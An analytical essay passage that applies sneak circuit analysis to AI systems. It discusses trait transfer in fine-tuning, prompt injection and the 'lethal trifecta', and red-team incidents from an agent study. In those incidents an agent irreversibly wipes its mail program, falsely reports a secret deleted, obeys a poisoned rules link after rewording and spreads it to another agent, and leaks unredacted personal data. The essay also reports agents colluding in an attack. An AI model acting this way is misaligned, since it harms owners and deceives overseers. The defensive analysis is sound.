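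A developer who has no drawing of the model can still draw the training process. The diagram would show which model wrote data for which student, and which starting model each came from. Making it requires good records but no interpretability research. Anyone reading it could look for a teacher and student that share a starting model. But a company that trains new models on the output of its older ones would find this clue almost everywhere, and would need some further sign to decide which cases to investigate.

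### The missing specification

A language model has no specification as complete as the one an engineer can consult for a relay. Its developers can write down aims and rules, but they can't list the right response to everything a user might type, and nobody who fine-tunes a model on numbers thinks to specify that its favorite animal should stay the same. Koessler and Schuett left out gap analysis, which compares a system with an ideal one, for a similar reason. It helps little when nobody knows what the ideal system would look like. If it is unclear what "correct" means for a model, the claim that every component was correct may have no clear meaning either.

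The number experiments avoid some of this difficulty because their components have narrow jobs. Anyone can check whether a reply contains only numbers. But whether the filter worked depends on how we define its job. It did remove everything except numbers, but if its job was to keep the teacher's trait out of the training data, it failed, and the case belongs to ordinary failure analysis.

A related effect called phantom transfer shows how much can depend on that wording. The teacher answers ordinary requests while under instructions to favor something, such as the United Kingdom. A filter removes any answer that mentions the target, and an AI judge that knows the target has the job of flagging even subtle signs of the preference. Students acquire the preference anyway, including students built from a different starting model. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint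 traces of the preference in the surviving answers, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading them. The judge had missed some of the signs it was supposed to catch, so a component failed. The number sequences do not appear to contain readable hints of this kind, so they are a better example of a sneak path, although phantom transfer looks more impressive at first.

Recognizing unintended behavior doesn't always require a complete specification. It is obvious without one that a rocket engine should not stop four inches above the pad, and that training a model on numbers should not make it fond of cats. Judging is harder when developers want a lesson to spread. Nief and colleagues observed that it is not always clear which kinds of generalization are desirable. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand polite replies to customers wants the model to be polite when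 answering other questions too. It would not want the model to also become more willing to agree with customers who are wrong. Both changes could come from the same training, and the company has probably never written down how far the lesson should spread. Circuit designers don't have this problem, because they never rely on current reaching new equipment by paths they didn't design.

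## AI agents whose tools and permissions combine in unplanned ways

An agent's connections are much easier to inspect than a model's weights. Someone chose, named and connected each tool, so a configuration file usually lists most of what an analyst would want to put in a diagram.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents and invited researchers to break them. Twenty took part over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on isolated machines using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and scheduled tasks. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, an account on the chat service Discord, email, files for long-term memory, and a command line on which it could run almost anything. Each agent could also edit its own instruction files.

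The researchers wanted to show that such incidents could happen, and did not measure how often they do. They let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security guidance warns against, and gave the agents more freedom than the default settings allow. A careful company would probably see fewer incidents. When Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "refused" or "believed" something, they mean only what it wrote and did, and such words are used the same way here.

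### Three incidents

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed in a public channel that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a message, so it looked for other means and eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped the mail program from its machine, lost access to its email, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's server and had to reinstall the mail program by hand.

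So the agent blocked a function its owner wanted and did not perform the one the researcher had asked for. The command line ran the commands it received, and the provider kept a message that nobody had told it to delete. Both would have behaved the same way if they had been free of defects. The model is harder to judge because no specification covers every request a stranger might make. But it falsely reported that the secret was gone, and it is hard to imagine a specification that would allow that.

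The false report was therefore a failure of one part, while the loss of the mail program came more from the combination of parts. Ash had no way to delete just one message, but it did have a command line that could remove the whole program and a chat channel through which a stranger could approve the removal. Shapira and colleagues put more of the blame on the agent, which could have suggested that the researcher change the password. That is fair, but although an owner can't give the agent common sense, they can quickly add a tool for deleting messages.

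In another incident, the researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the ordinary correspondence of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the number directly, but provided the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead. The refusal blocked one route to the number and left another open, much as the emergency switch in Miller's cargo door bypassed the landing-gear contact. But if the model's job was to keep the number from strangers, the model itself failed.

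The third incident is the clearest example. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, each time giving an opinion and asking a follow-up question. They did this for about an hour, designing a coordination protocol along the way, and then shut down the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. Both agents followed their instructions. Neither instruction would have caused a loop without the other, but an analyst who diagrammed the two together would have seen the loop.

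The researcher built that ring on purpose, which weakens the comparison. The researcher was trying to reproduce an earlier exchange that had seemed accidental and had alarmed the owner into taking Flux down. A user turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages. In a simpler case that was a real accident, an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop.

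### One dangerous setting out of eight

An email assistant might have permission to read mail from strangers, read private files and send mail. Each permission can be on or off, which gives eight possible settings. A stranger could email the assistant an instruction to look up something private and send it back, and the assistant might follow it.

| Reads strangers' mail | Reads private files | Sends mail | Most the message can achieve |
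|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Nothing, as the assistant never reads it |
| Off | On | Off | Nothing, as the assistant never reads it |
| Off | Off | On | Nothing, as the assistant never reads it |
| Off | On | On | Nothing, as the assistant never reads it |
| On | Off | Off | A misled assistant with nothing to take and no way to send it |
| On | On | Off | An opened file whose contents go nowhere |
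| On | Off | On | An outgoing email with nothing private in it |
| On | On | On | Private data sent to the stranger |

The stranger's message can cause private data to leak only under the last setting. A tester who tried the permissions one at a time, or even in pairs, would find nothing wrong, much as ordinary tests would miss the pulsing car radio. The path is easy to follow on a drawing, even for someone who knows nothing about the model's weights. The stranger's message and the private files both lead to the assistant, which leads to the outgoing mail.

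The drawing has to show everything each permission reaches, though. The table assumes that strangers' mail arrives in a separate inbox. If the same inbox also holds the owner's private correspondence, switching off access to the private files does not help, because the assistant can still read private mail that an attacker could steal.

Simon Willison, a software developer, named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The risk comes from prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it was only supposed to read. Everything reaches the model as one sequence of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's.

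The trifecta works much like one of Boeing's clues. It is what dozens of incidents Willison had collected, in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others, had in common, so an analyst can use it to decide where to look. The companies fixed most of the incidents promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools themselves have no company to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether. He has little faith in filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

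That advice matters because people rarely get the whole trifecta from a single tool or package. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 publicly available tools, from 1,360 packages, built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It sorted them by much the same three abilities. Tests confirmed that 1,062 tools had at least one of the abilities, but only two tools and two packages had all three.

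An inspector who approved these packages separately would therefore almost never see the full combination. Yet 487 of the confirmed tools could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, which gives about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool for each role. It is enough to label each tool with its roles and check whether any one agent has all three, so nobody needs to test every combination.

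### Searching an agent's connections

A clue finds only the problems that match it, and an agent can leak private information without any message from a stranger. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email explaining the change to a colleague reveals what the appointment is for. This is the setting in the table above where only strangers' mail is switched off. It looked safe because the table considered only what a stranger's message could do.

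Doshi and colleagues then wrote a simplified formal model of such an agent and used a program to check every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without rules on where data could go, the program quickly found a leak. With rules that kept private details out of emails unless the user agreed, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify attendees. Boeing told its analysts not to try every combination of switches, but a computer can do so for a system this small. The guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly, and the group had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

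In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to Boeing's whole procedure. They built four agents, for office work, programming, social media and data analysis, with 121 tool functions among them. They drew a line from one function to another wherever the first's output could serve as the second's input. A program then traced all 608 loop-free routes from functions that read a user's data to functions that send data to someone else.

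The team wrote about five ordinary requests for each route and ran them. On 347 routes, or 57%, the agent sent out more data than the user had asked for or the task required. In their example, a user wants to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the credit card number and security code. Nobody attacked the agent. The file tool returned the whole file, as file tools do, and the model passed on too much of it.

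Roughly a third of the requests on those 347 routes leaked nothing. Lin and colleagues could tell from their drawing only what the agent might do, and had to run it to learn more, unlike Boeing's analysts, who could work out from a drawing what the current in a circuit would do. Lin and colleagues' drawing also missed 20 of 321 real connections, mostly ones that the tools' descriptions did not mention, and included 11 that did not exist.

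Other connections don't appear in a list of tools. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which analyzes agents' code, points out that an agent's behavior can also depend on its memory, the documents it retrieves, the plans it writes and messages from other agents.

In another example, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for its chat server and save a link to them in its memory file. The rules stayed on a website where the researcher could change them at any time. At first Ash refused to follow about half of the new instructions the researcher slipped in, but after some rewording it complied every time. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. Boeing had to draw extra branches where a relay in one tree moved a contact in another, and an analyst would have to do the same for that link. The analyst would also have to check who else can write to each file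 an agent reads.

### Hazards beyond the wiring

A search for paths also requires someone to decide first what must not flow where. Doshi and colleagues used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Koessler and Schuett recommended to AI companies, to help decide this. Like sneak circuit analysis, STPA looks for hazards that can arise even when every component works, but it starts from commands and the feedback from them.

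The analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and teams as well as machines. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each harmful case could come about.

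In the case of the wiped mail program, this would direct attention to the report that came back. The researcher learned from Ash that the secret was gone, and nothing in the setup compared Ash's report with the mailbox on the provider's server. A search for data paths has no reason to ask about a missing check. (Boeing's analysts might have caught it anyway, as a sneak indication.)

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of the safeguards an AI company might put around an agent that it uses for research but does not fully trust. Some of the causes it identifies are technical, such as a command not taking full effect and nobody checking. Others involve people. Staff might delay a shutdown under pressure to finish important research, security staff might lack the authority to insist on one, or a human reviewer might be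 open to persuasion. Even a complete diagram of the tools would omit these causes, because none of them is a connection between tools.

Mylius demonstrated the method only on paper, following one of 18 hazards through four commands. The sketch he compared his results with was never presented as complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. As evidence that the method is useful in practice, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

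STPA can also find timing faults that a Boeing sneak circuit analyst would recognize. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. One hazard was that the tool might email a report before errors in it were resolved. This could happen even with the checker and the email function both working, if nothing made the email wait for the check.

### Agents that look for a path

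Perhaps the most serious objection to the comparison is that an agent can look for another path when one is closed, or make a new connection, and electric current can't do either. Ash, finding no way to delete a message, kept looking until it found something drastic. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. A drawing of the connections that people made can't show a connection that an agent has yet to make, and a list of clues from past accidents may not cover it either.

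Agents also differ from current in that they do not always take an open path. Jarvis shared its storage with the mail server and could probably have altered the stored emails directly. A researcher made some ingenious attempts to get it to do so, and it declined each time. When Zhao and colleagues planted instructions for seven models to find, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never sent any data out in 75 trials each, although their tools would have let them.

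Such a path may still be open, because zero leaks in 75 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4%. An agent that takes a path once in a thousand runs on average has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of taking it at least once in a thousand independent runs. An attacker who learns from each refusal, as the researcher with the editable rules did, can improve on those odds.

The best reply to the objection is that removing a connection helps no matter what the agent is looking for. If the email assistant has no means of sending anything, the data stays inside whether a stranger tricks the assistant, it makes an honest mistake, or it searches hard for a way to send the data out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving agents only the tools they need for the task, and putting rules between tools so that one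 that reads web pages cannot direct one that sends email. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these limits, so that they hold even when the model behaves badly.

This reply works only while the limit holds. Removing the email tool achieves little if the agent has a command line and an internet connection, because it can write its own mail program. An agent may also find a flaw in the software that confines it. In that case a component has failed, whereas sneak circuit analysis assumes that none has.

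Some jobs also need every connection. An assistant that answers strangers' questions from a company's private files needs all three permissions to work. The company can require a person to approve each message, but Doshi and colleagues note that people who face too many such requests get used to them and stop paying attention. They propose asking for approval only when a real loss is possible.

Removing a connection can also open a worse path. On the launch pad, disconnecting the tail plug sent the current through the engine-off coil. The agent Ash wiped its mail program because it had no tool for deleting a single email. Anyone who removes a tool from an agent therefore has to redraw the system without it and check what the agent could use instead.
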